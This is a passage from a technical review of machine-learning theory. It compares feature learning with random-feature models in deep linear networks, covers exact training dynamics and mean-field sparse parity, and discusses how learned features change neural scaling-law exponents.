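The first two terms are the error of the average prediction, which is the minimum-norm least-squares fit. The last term is the scatter in the M − n directions that the samples do not determine.

A random-feature model with one hidden layer wider than n has a less accurate average but less scatter:

(1 − ψ) + σ²ψ/(1 − ψ) + (1 − ψ + σ²)ψ/(h − ψ) + v(1 − ψ)(1 − ψ/h).

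For the trained network, the average prediction is exactly that of plain regression, whatever the width and depth. Only the scatter changes, from v(1 − ψ) to v(1 − ψ)C. With one hidden layer, C solves

C = 1 − ψ/h + ψ/(hṽC), where ṽ = v(1 − ψ)/(1 − ψ + σ²).

C has a simple meaning. With the later layers fixed, the prior on w is an isotropic Gaussian whose scale depends on those layers. The posterior is therefore a mixture of plain regressions with different prior variances, and training can only change the weight on each variance. On isotropic data, a deep linear network learns only the overall scale of w beyond what plain regression learns.

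The table gives test errors for n = M/2, v = 4 and no label noise. "Averaged" means averaging the predictions of all posterior draws.

| Width p/M | Random features, one draw | Trained, one draw | Random features, averaged | Trained, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 3.33 | 1.59 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
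| 0.5 | diverges | 1.50 | diverges | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Every draw in this example has an error above 1, the error from predicting zero. The prior allows weights that are much too large, and most of the trained network's improvement comes from shrinking them.

### Double descent and narrow layers

With label noise, the test errors of both deep models diverge at n = M if all layers are wider than M. This is the usual double descent in the number of samples. Without label noise, the trained network has no peak.

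A hidden layer narrower than M changes the random-feature model much more. Its error then diverges at n = p, even without label noise, so double descent also appears as the width varies. Only the narrowest layer matters for the position of the peak, and the order of the layers makes no difference. Past the peak, the error without label noise is

ψ(1 − h)/(ψ − h),

which approaches the error floor 1 − h as the number of samples grows. With h = 0.25 and n = 2M it is 0.86.

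The trained network recovers the target exactly in this case. One hidden unit is enough, because its weights can point along θ and later layers only have to pass the result on. This is the largest difference between the two models, and it is the same advantage that the single feature θ·z had over random projections. If every layer is wider than M and n exceeds M, the two models have the same error, σ²/(ψ − 1).

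### The best width

The best width for the trained network is always an extreme. A very wide layer keeps the prior's scale, so C is close to 1. As the width goes to zero, C approaches 1/ṽ, the scale implied by the labels. Narrow networks are therefore better if ṽ > 1, when the prior scale is too large, and wide ones are better if ṽ < 1.

Wider is also better for random features when ṽ ≤ 1. When ṽ > 1, the best width above n is

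p = n·ṽ^(1/(L+1)) / (ṽ^(1/(L+1)) − 1),

which is p = M in the table's example. Near p = n the average prediction becomes very poor, while in very wide layers there is too much scatter. (Much narrower models have a lower error still in this example, but only because they predict almost nothing.)

Depth involves the same trade-off. With n = M/2, v = 4 and layers of width 1.5M, the random-feature error falls from 2.50 with no hidden layer to 2.08 with one, 1.89 with two and 1.84 with three, then rises to 1.90 with four. A trained network would keep improving with depth in this setting.

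### Why the first correction is the same

Both models approach plain regression as their layers get wider. The first correction for finite width is also identical. Each hidden layer adds

[(1 − ψ)(1 − v) + σ²]·ψ/h

to the error. For equal widths, the gap between the models is

(1 − ψ + σ²)·(L(L + 1)/(2ṽ))·(ψ/h)²,

plus higher-order terms. In the table's example with p = 10M, finite width lowers both errors by about 0.074, and they differ by only 0.0004. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues warn that a first-order calculation of the test error therefore can't show whether a benefit of finite width comes from feature learning.

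The reason is similar to that for the cancellation after one gradient step. Training shifts the hidden layers toward ones that explain the labels well, and this depends only on the inner products they produce between training inputs. To first order, the shift adds terms to the kernel that depend on a new input z only through its inner products z·z_i with the training inputs. A readout that fits every label exactly makes the same predictions with or without these terms, so one draw from a wide trained network performs about as well as one random-feature model.

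When the predictions are averaged, the models differ at first order: the random-feature model has an excess error of (1 − ψ + σ²)ψ/h per layer, and the trained network has none. However, an ensemble of random-feature models with independent hidden layers wider than n would have the same average prediction as the trained network. At these widths, the trained network's advantage comes from averaging over many feature maps, not from finding a better one.

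Zavatone-Veth and colleagues derived the learning curves with the replica method, assuming a symmetry that could fail for trained networks. The results agree with simulations at M = 100 and, for layers of equal width, with a formula that Li and Sompolinsky had earlier derived by a different method. A calculation without replicas also confirms that the average prediction is the same as in plain regression.

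### Exact training dynamics of a small linear network

In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, Xu and Ziyin solve exactly for the path that training takes, which a Bayesian posterior does not describe. Their solution covers a linear network with one hidden layer of any finite width, any initial weights and a separate learning rate for each layer. It requires all inputs to lie on one line through the origin, which reduces the training set to a single effective data point.

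In the simplest case, this point has length 1 and label y > 0, and both layers have learning rate η. The output is c·(u·w), where u is the readout, w contains the first-layer weights along the line, and c is a fixed output scale. Gradient flow makes the sum w + u grow by some factor √s and makes the difference w − u shrink by the same factor. With A = |w + u|²/4 and B = |w − u|²/4 at the start, s moves steadily from 1 to the solution of

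c(As − B/s) = y.

The speed of learning is proportional to

ηc·√(y² + 4c²AB).

The first term under the root comes from the target and the second from the initial weights. If the second dominates and A ≈ B, then s stays close to 1 and the network is in the kernel regime. For layers of equal length, this happens when the initial weights, if parallel, would give an output far larger than the label, so a tiny rotation is enough to fit it.

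Outside the kernel regime, Xu and Ziyin distinguish three mechanisms:

- **Alignment** is an increase in the cosine of the angle between u and w. It occurs when the initial output is below y.
- **Disalignment** is a decrease in this cosine. It occurs when the layers start out nearly parallel and the output is too large.
- **Rescaling** is a change in the lengths of u and w. It usually accompanies the other two, but it is the only mechanism if the layers start exactly parallel.

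They consider rescaling unlikely to have much to do with learning actual features, since normalising a layer's output does not usually hurt performance.

The output scale has a large effect. With 10,000 hidden units, initial weights of variance 1 and y = 2, the cosine rises from about 0 to 0.89 for c = 1/p but only to 0.02 for c = 1/√p. The regime depends on how c, the initial variances and the learning rate change with width. The table shows four common choices, each with a learning rate that keeps the training time finite.

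| Scaling | c | Variance of u | Variance of w | Learning rate | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | 1/√p | 1 | 1 | constant | kernel |
| Mean field | 1/p | 1 | 1 | ∝ p | feature learning |
| Xavier | 1 | 1/p | 1/p | constant | feature learning |
| Kaiming | 1 | 1/p | 1 | ∝ 1/p | kernel |

Changing c and η together can move any of these initialisations into the feature-learning regime. For Kaiming initialisation, c = 1/p with η ∝ p works.

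### Tests on nonlinear networks

Xu and Ziyin observed alignment and disalignment in two-layer networks with four nonlinear activation functions, including ReLU and sigmoid. In a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, successive layers also became more aligned, unless the initial weights were large.

In experiments with two-layer ReLU networks of different widths trained on CIFAR-10, moving the Kaiming-initialized network into the feature-learning regime raised test accuracy by about 5%, and moving the Xavier-initialized network into the kernel regime lowered it by about 10%. The theory also predicts that the relative change in the weights shrinks as a power of width in the kernel regime, with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three kernel scalings tested. The measured exponents were 0.47, 1.08 and 1.93.

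Xu and Ziyin's evidence that disalignment harms performance is weaker. Larger initial weights made an 18-layer image network less accurate on test photographs and gave its trained weights a larger norm, although the network still fitted all its training data. Xu and Ziyin interpret the larger norm as a sign of misaligned layers, but the weights may have stayed large because they started large, and this experiment did not measure the angles.

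In the solvable model, feature learning doesn't improve the final test error, because every initialisation that reaches the minimum gives the same least-squares slope along the line, whether or not the kernel changed. During training, the test error may fall, rise, or fall and then rise. The accuracy gains on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something that one-dimensional linear regression leaves out.

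### Abrupt alignment in nonlinear networks

Learned features can help much more when the target is nonlinear. *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, by Göring, Nam and colleagues, describes a two-layer network trained by gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise. After long enough training, the weights are samples from a Bayesian posterior, as in the deep linear model, but the hidden units are nonlinear.

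The main test is sparse parity. The input is M = 35 numbers equal to +1 or −1, and the target is the product of four of them. No single input, pair or triple correlates with this target. There are 52,360 products of four inputs, and a kernel that treats all inputs alike weights all of these products equally. With 1,000 samples, such a kernel captures on average at most about 2% of such a target.

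The exact posterior is intractable because each neuron's weights depend on those of all the others. Mean-field theory replaces the influence of the other neurons by their average output, so that every neuron is an independent draw from one distribution. Let m be the coefficient of the target in this average output, with 0 for nothing learned and 1 for the full target. Then

m = (1 − m)·R(m),

where R measures how strongly a typical neuron correlates with the target. The factor 1 − m is the part still to be learned, which pulls the neurons towards the target. If the network is infinitely wide and in the kernel scaling, R is a constant and m grows smoothly with the number of samples, as in kernel ridge regression. At finite width, the pull changes the neurons' weights, which changes R. Once the data are strong enough to overcome the prior and the penalty on large activations, m increases abruptly.

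Göring and colleagues call this a phase transition and derive the noise level at which it occurs with unlimited data. Their derivation assumes that each neuron's weights lie in the best direction. Without this assumption, randomly drawn neurons have small chance correlations with the target, so m would be small before the transition rather than exactly zero. The jump also creates an outlying eigenvalue in the kernel, much like the spikes after a gradient step.

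### Matching the trained networks

In ReLU networks with 512 hidden units, the transition occurred between 100 and 1,000 samples. The mean-field theory predicted its onset fairly well, but after the transition the test error fell much faster than the theory predicted.

The trained weights suggest why. Only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly correlated with the target, and their weights on the four relevant inputs were far larger than on the other 31. Göring and colleagues attribute this to competition. All neurons respond to the same remaining error, but those that happen to be better aligned receive larger updates. As they improve, they reduce the error that the other neurons could learn from, and weight decay then keeps those neurons' weights small. Mean-field theory misses this because it assumes every neuron is pushed in the same average way.

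To improve the match, they gave the weights on each input j their own prior variance and fitted that variance to the data. In a wide network, the fitted variance is approximately the average of w_j² over the neurons. Slightly larger weights on a relevant input therefore weaken the penalty on those weights, which lets them grow further. This method, automatic relevance determination, comes from earlier work on Bayesian neural networks.

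With this addition, the theory closely reproduced the test error across a grid of sample sizes and noise levels. It matched the position and sharpness of the transition, as well as a range in which moderate noise reduced the number of samples needed. Göring and colleagues also report results for 18-dimensional Gaussian inputs with a target that is a polynomial of one direction.

A theorem shows that the added variances remove a dependence on the input dimension M. For a parity of k inputs with unlimited data, the highest noise variance at which the network can learn scales as 1/√(Mk) in the plain theory and as 1/√k in the extended one. But the proof assumes that the weights on relevant inputs already have a larger variance than the others, by an amount that doesn't shrink as M grows. Initial weight variances are of order 1/M, so the assumed difference is relatively large when M is large.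 The theorem shows that the extended model can exploit an early preference for the relevant inputs, but it doesn't show that the model can develop that preference on its own.

The extended theory also adds a variance for each input, which the trained network's prior does not have. With Gaussian inputs and isotropic initial weights, a fully connected network learns a direction equally well whether it involves two inputs or all of them. The extended theory would treat these cases differently, because there are no inputs to single out when all of them matter equally. The polynomial target depended on only two of the 18 inputs, so the results for it do not test this difference. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suit sparse targets best.

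### What counts as a benefit of learning

The value of feature learning differs across the three models partly because it is measured against different baselines. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues compare test errors at the same architecture and find a large gain only when the random layers are narrow, a bottleneck that plain regression on the inputs would also remove. Xu and Ziyin count any change in the kernel as feature learning, whether or not it affects the predictions. Göring and colleagues find a very large gain because they compare against the infinite-width kernel on a target that this kernel can barely learn.

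Linearity limits the possible gain because a readout on the raw inputs can already represent the target. Learned features can correct a bad projection or adjust the scale, but they can't represent a product of four inputs. Isotropic data remove another possible gain, since the input distribution doesn't indicate which directions matter. With spiked inputs, one gradient step in a deep linear network was sometimes enough to beat tuned ridge regression.

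Bayesian sampling doesn't show the effects of limited training time. Its results don't depend on the learning rates or the particular initial weights, although Xu and Ziyin show that both affect the features gradient flow learns. This matters even more for sparse parity, because the posterior may favour aligned weights long before training reaches them. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* notes that such theories also describe the learned features only indirectly, through self-consistent equations.

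## Feature learning and scaling exponents

Learned features may lower the test error by a constant factor, or they may change the rate at which it falls. A constant factor does not change the exponent of the power law, so a model with fixed features can make up the difference with more resources. A higher exponent gives an advantage that grows as resources increase. With a fixed random projection, the exponents come from the latent spectrum. If gradient descent also trains the projection, whether the exponents change depends on the task and on whether training time, the number of features or the number of samples is the resource that grows.

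### A projection that gradient descent can change

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, start from a random projection of a large latent space and then let training alter it. The latent features are uncorrelated, with variances ψ_k ∝ k^(−α) and α > 1. (This α equals 1 + α in the notation of Maloney and colleagues.) The labels y = θ·z have no noise, and the network computes

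x = Wz and f(z) = a·x/p.

Let r = θ − Wᵀa/p be the error in the network's effective weights, and let S be the covariance of z within a fresh batch of B samples. Each step of size η makes the updates

a ← a + ηWSr,

W ← W + ηγ·a(rᵀS)(W₀ᵀW₀/p),

where W₀ is the initial projection and γ sets how fast the projection learns relative to the readout. With γ = 0 the map is frozen. The test error is rᵀΨr.

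The factor W₀ᵀW₀/p, which ordinary gradient descent would not include, keeps the rows of W within the span of the initial rows. Without it, a single trained feature would be enough to fit the target, and model size would hardly matter. Bordelon and colleagues show that the updates are equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on a network with a frozen projection W₀, a trainable p × p matrix that starts as the identity, and a readout. The trainable matrix only recombines the p original features, so it can change how fast the network learns each direction but can't lower the error floor.

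### Hard, easy and super-easy tasks

The difficulty parameter β describes how much of the target lies in weak directions. The target variance beyond the first k latent directions falls as k^(−αβ), so a small β means that much of the target lies where the latent variance is low. Bordelon and colleagues call a task

- hard if β < 1,
- easy if 1 < β < 2 − 1/α,
- super-easy if β > 2 − 1/α.

The squared length of θ is infinite when β is below 1 and finite when β is above 1, so no readout of finite norm can represent a hard target (β < 1), even at infinite width. On super-easy tasks, the error from unlearned directions falls so fast that the noise from small batches eventually exceeds it.

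The random targets of Maloney and colleagues are always hard, because giving every latent direction the same average weight implies β = 1 − 1/α, which is 0.5 when α = 2. Real image tasks also look hard by this measure. Bordelon and colleagues estimate β at about 0.3 for a convolutional network on MNIST and 0.075 for a larger one on CIFAR images.

### Why only hard tasks gain a better exponent

Suppose that the width and the batch size are unlimited and the steps are small. The error in latent direction k then approximately obeys

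dr_k/dt = −s(t)ψ_k r_k, with s(t) = 1 + γ|a|²/p.

For the frozen map, s = 1. By time t, the readout has learned the directions with ψ_k above about 1/t, roughly the first t^(1/α), and the remaining target variance is of order t^(−β).

If the projection also learns, a larger readout a increases its gradients, and s rises. The calculation is the same as before with t replaced by T, the integral of s over time, so the test error falls as T^(−β). The updates also show that |a|²/p grows at the rate 2(θ − r)ᵀΨr, and this rate falls as T^(−β) too.

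For β > 1, the readout only has to reach a finite norm, so the total growth at this rate is finite. The speed s therefore levels off and the exponent stays at β. If s settles at 2 and β = 1.25, the late-time test error is 2^(−1.25), or 42%, of the frozen map's error.

For β < 1, the total is infinite and s keeps growing. Try T = t^c. Then s grows as t^(c−1), and its rate of change, t^(c−2), has to match t^(−cβ). This gives c = 2/(1 + β), so the test error falls as

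t^(−2β/(1+β)).

Feature learning nearly doubles the exponent for very hard tasks but does not change it at β = 1. At β = 0.5, it raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67, so training a hundred times longer cuts the test error by a factor of 22 instead of 10.

Bordelon and colleagues also reach this exponent by successive approximation. Calculating the growth of s from the frozen map's error gives β(2 − β), or 0.75 at β = 0.5. This is too high, because the actual error falls faster and leaves less error to drive the growth. Repeating the calculation with the corrected error gives 0.625, then 0.69, and eventually 0.67. Simulations of the model agree with this exponent and with the full mean-field equations, which replace the random projection and batches with their average effects.

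The better exponent takes time to appear. The first-order correction to s is about γt^(1−β), which reaches 1 at t = γ^(−1/(1−β)). For β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, that is of order 100 time units. (Bordelon and colleagues estimate γ^(−(1+β)/(1−β)), or 1,000, because they leave γ out of the error when they feed it back into the speed.)

During training, the kernel gains a spike along the target and grows in overall size, s(t). Only the growth in size affects the exponent. Since s multiplies every direction equally, the trained map follows the same course as the frozen one, only faster. In this approximation, a frozen map whose step size grew in proportion to s(t) would have the same exponent. This speed-up is therefore closer to the rescaling in the deep linear network than to a better choice of directions. It is limited in practice because gradient descent becomes unstable once the step size times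 the kernel's largest eigenvalue exceeds 2.

### Model size, data and compute

After long training with p features, the test error levels off at order p^(−αβ) for β < 2, whether or not the projection is trained. Likewise, if training reuses a fixed set of n samples until convergence, the error is of order n^(−αβ) in both cases.

Training on fresh batches is different because more steps also mean more data. For α = 2 and β = 0.5, a single pass over n samples gives an exponent of 0.5 with the frozen feature map and 0.67 with the trained one. Training to convergence on the same samples gives 1 for both, so on these data feature learning closes part of the gap between a single pass and convergence.

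Bordelon and colleagues also ask how best to split a fixed amount of compute between p and t, assuming compute is proportional to pt. The table gives the resulting exponents for α = 2.

| Task | Training time, frozen | Training time, trained | Compute, frozen | Compute, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Easy, β = 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Super-easy, β = 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

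The training-time columns assume unlimited width and batch size. For the hard task, the best width grows as compute to the power 0.33 with the frozen map and 0.40 with the trained one. Training makes more progress per step with feature learning, so a larger share of any extra compute should go to increasing model size than with the frozen map.

### Tests on nonlinear networks

Nothing guarantees that these exponents apply to nonlinear networks. Bordelon and colleagues first tested them on four-layer networks that learn a function of one angle. The target's Fourier coefficients fall as k^(−q), and the activation is the ReLU raised to a power r′, which gives

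α = 2r′ and β = (2q − 1)/(2r′).

The same function can therefore be easy for one network and hard for another. With q = 2, β is 1.5 for the ordinary ReLU but 0.75 for the squared ReLU. The measured slopes closely matched the predictions when either the target or the activation changed. Feature learning did not change the late slope when β > 1.

On a million generated MNIST digits, the convolutional network also matched the predicted increase in the exponent from 0.3 to 0.46. On CIFAR-5M, a much larger version of CIFAR-10, the residual network at first followed the predicted exponent of 0.14, but with strong feature learning its error later fell faster than predicted. Its kernel had also changed direction, and the top eigenvector captured more of the target. The model excludes features outside the initial span, and its exponent depends only on the kernel's overall growth, so either restriction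 could explain the discrepancy.

A small transformer trained to predict the next word had roughly twice the exponent with strong feature learning as with weak. This is looser evidence because the training used cross-entropy loss, the agreement was only approximate and limited to early times, and the comparison used the first-order estimate β(2 − β), which is almost the same as 2β/(1 + β) for small β.

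### Training from very small weights

Feature learning does not always improve the exponent in training time. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) study networks that start close to zero. To leading order, the output of many architectures is then quadratic in the weights, and for suitable data training splits into independent modes. Each mode stays near zero, grows exponentially and then saturates. If the initial weights have scale ε, mode k switches on at about

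t_k = ln(1/ε)/ζ_k,

where ζ_k is its growth rate. The loss falls in steps, but many steps can merge into a power law. If ζ_k falls as k^(−u) and the target variance in mode k as k^(−w), the exponent is (w − 1)/u.

For uncorrelated latent features and positive target weights, the growth rate is proportional to ψ_kθ_k, the covariance between feature and label. With the power-law data of Bordelon and colleagues, the exponent becomes

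2αβ/(α + αβ + 1).

For α = 2 and β = 0.5, this exponent is 0.5, exactly the same as for the frozen map. For β = 1.25 it is 0.91, compared with 1.25 for the frozen map. A weak mode takes a long time to start growing when its growth depends on tiny weights, and this delay can outweigh the benefit of the learned features.

Ziyin and colleagues confirmed their power law in a network whose hidden units received separate Fourier features. An ordinary network given the raw input did not follow a power law, so the power law depends on having separate modes to begin with.

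### When only the labels reveal the useful directions

Bordelon and colleagues find no gain in the sample exponent because the input variances already put the latent directions in a useful order. Isotropic inputs give a frozen map no such order to use. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with two small networks and noisy labels.

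One network computes Σ_i a_iw_iz_i, so each input has its own pair of weights. Weight decay penalises a_i² + w_i². For a fixed product θ_i = a_iw_i, the smallest possible penalty is 2|θ_i|, so training amounts to the lasso, a regression that penalises absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero. Let the target weights have typical size i^(−b) with b > 1/2. With suitable weight decay and n well below M, the test error falls as

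n^(−1+1/(2b)),

up to logarithmic factors.

Ridge regression on the same inputs has no comparable power law. Even without label noise, it leaves at least a fraction 1 − n/M of the target variance unexplained, which is 99% for 100 samples in 10,000 dimensions and 90% for 1,000. With b = 1, the same increase in samples cuts the learned network's error by a factor of about three. The network's advantage depends on treating each coordinate separately. If the target were sparse in another, unknown basis, nothing about this network would lead it to find that basis.

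The other network has quadratic hidden units and can learn arbitrary directions. It has the same exponent, with n/M in place of n, because each direction has M coordinates to estimate. In both networks, too little weight decay lets the network fit label noise, and the error rises again as n (or n/M for the quadratic network) approaches M.

These rates describe the minimum of an ordinary training loss, not how training reaches it. Defilippis and colleagues argue that this minimum is easy to reach when the network is wide enough. They derived the rates using equations outside the range where they have proofs, although simulations agreed closely.

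### Recovering latent features one after another

Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, obtain the same exponent for a target with several layers. The inputs z are again isotropic Gaussian. Let F(z) contain all Hermite polynomials of degree d in z, of which there are about M^d. The target is

h_i = A_i·F(z), u = Σ_i v_i(h_i² − 1)/√2, y = g(u),

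where the A_i are random vectors and the strengths v_i have size proportional to i^(−b) and random signs. The number of hidden features h_i is a small power of M.

The learning algorithm works layer by layer. It first computes the matrix

Ĉ = (1/n) Σ_j y_j (F_jF_jᵀ − I)/√2

over the training samples. Its expected value is proportional to Σ_i v_iA_iA_iᵀ, so its top eigenvectors estimate the A_i. The algorithm uses them to compute the h_i, estimates the v_i in a similar but much smaller calculation, and finally fits g by ridge regression on fixed functions of the single number u.

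Sampling noise in Ĉ has size of order √(M^d/n). Feature i stands out once its strength exceeds this noise, which requires

n_i ≈ M^d i^(2b)

samples. For b = 1, the tenth feature needs a hundred times as many samples as the first. With n samples the algorithm recovers about (n/M^d)^(1/(2b)) features, and the rest leave a test error of order

Σ v_i² ≈ (n/M^d)^(−1+1/(2b)),

where the sum runs over the unrecovered features. Each recovery is abrupt, but together they produce a smooth power law.

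To prove this, Wortsman Zurich and colleagues show that n_i samples suffice and that the algorithm fails with slightly fewer. Without the second result, weak features might appear early and change the exponent. Standard bounds on eigenvectors depend on the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. These gaps become very small for weak features, so the proof instead expands each eigenvector around its noiseless value. They prove the error rate for b > 1/2 only for linear g and conjecture it for nonlinear g.

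Kernels that treat all input directions alike need more than about M^(2d) samples, because squaring the h_i doubles the degree. For M = 400 and d = 2, the two sample scales, M^d and M^(2d), are 160,000 and about 26 billion. Learning the hidden features therefore changes how the required sample size grows with the dimension.

In simulations with d = 2, features appeared in the predicted order and near the predicted sample sizes. Most of these simulations used b = 0.4, for which the theory doesn't predict a power law in the error, and at M = 400 they had only 20 hidden features. The simulations support the predicted recovery thresholds better than the predicted error exponent.

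### The limit for an ideal learner

The best possible learner could still have a better exponent than any of these methods. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculate its test error for labels from a network with one hidden layer,

y = Σ_i v_i φ(w_i·z) + ε, for i = 1, …, K.

The inputs are isotropic Gaussian and the w_i are random orthonormal directions. The strengths v_i again fall as i^(−b), and K grows in proportion to M. The ideal learner is given φ, the v_i and the noise level, but not the w_i. It predicts with the posterior average, which gives the lowest possible expected error E.

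For each feature, the learner faces a signal-to-noise ratio

R_i = (n/M)·v_i²/(σ² + E).

What it has not yet learned about the other features acts as extra label noise, much as the error floor does in ridge regression. Let c_i be the overlap between the true w_i and a draw from the posterior. Then c_i is the value of c between 0 and 1 that maximises

R_iG(c) + c + ln(1 − c),

where G(c) is the average of φ(t)φ(t′) for standard Gaussians t and t′ with correlation c, after removing the linear part of φ. The error is

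E = Σ_i v_i²(G(1) − G(c_i)),

and a computer solves for E and the overlaps together.

The theory requires φ to have no quadratic part, as with tanh, and the missing quadratic part makes the transitions sharp. For a cubic Hermite φ with unit variance, G(c) = c³. The overlap for this φ is zero until R_i reaches 1.46, where it jumps to about 0.65.

Let K_c be the number of features above the threshold. Each contributes an error of order M/n, while an unrecovered feature contributes about v_i². For b > 1/2 and n much smaller than K^(2b)M,

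K_c ≈ (n/M)^(1/(2b)) and E ≈ (n/M)^(−1+1/(2b)).

Once the learner has found all K features, more data only refine them, and the error falls as KM/n. With K = 100, M = 200 and b = 1, this scaling begins at around two million samples, up to a constant factor.

The derivation assumes, without full proof, that distinct features barely interact and that their combined error behaves like Gaussian noise. Monte Carlo simulations agreed with the predicted errors and overlaps. But Nguyen and Barbier started the simulations with the first K_c features already correct, so the simulations do not test whether K_c is right.

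They also trained ordinary networks with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. At 40,000 samples, a network narrower than the one that generated the labels had a lower test error than a full-width network, which fitted noise in directions it could not learn. Below the best width, the error fell roughly as width to the power 1 − 2b. Networks with about K_c hidden units came close to both of the ideal learner's exponents. With the most data, roughly the weakest 5% of features remained unlearned, either because Adam needs a stronger signal or because of the training settings.

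### Where the power law lies

| Model | What follows a power law | Learner | Test error for large n or t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues | Latent variances and target | Modified gradient descent | t^(−2β/(1+β)) if β < 1, otherwise t^(−β) |
| Defilippis and colleagues, quadratic network | Target strengths | Minimum of a loss with weight decay | (n/M)^(−1+1/(2b)) |
| Wortsman Zurich and colleagues | Strengths of hidden polynomials | Layer-by-layer spectral method | (n/M^d)^(−1+1/(2b)) |
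| Nguyen and Barbier | Strengths of hidden units | Ideal Bayesian learner | (n/M)^(−1+1/(2b)), then n^(−1) |

Only the first row describes a training process step by step. The spectral method is efficient but needs to be given the degree and layer structure of the target. The ideal learner may need an impractical amount of computation. The shared sample exponent suggests that practical methods can match the ideal rate, though possibly with higher thresholds for each feature. A constant-factor increase in those thresholds would not change the exponent. Nguyen and Barbier cite related work on narrower networks in which an efficient algorithm had a different exponent for some activations.

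The exponent also depends on where in the network the power law lies. When Nguyen and Barbier add a second hidden layer and give only its readout a power law, the ideal learner recovers nothing until n is of order K₁M, where K₁ is the width of the first layer. Beyond that point, its error falls as K₁M/n regardless of the readout, because the first-layer features are equally strong and the learner finds them all at once. In the hierarchical target of Wortsman Zurich and colleagues, the hard-to-find features have unequal strengths, so the error still follows the slower power law.
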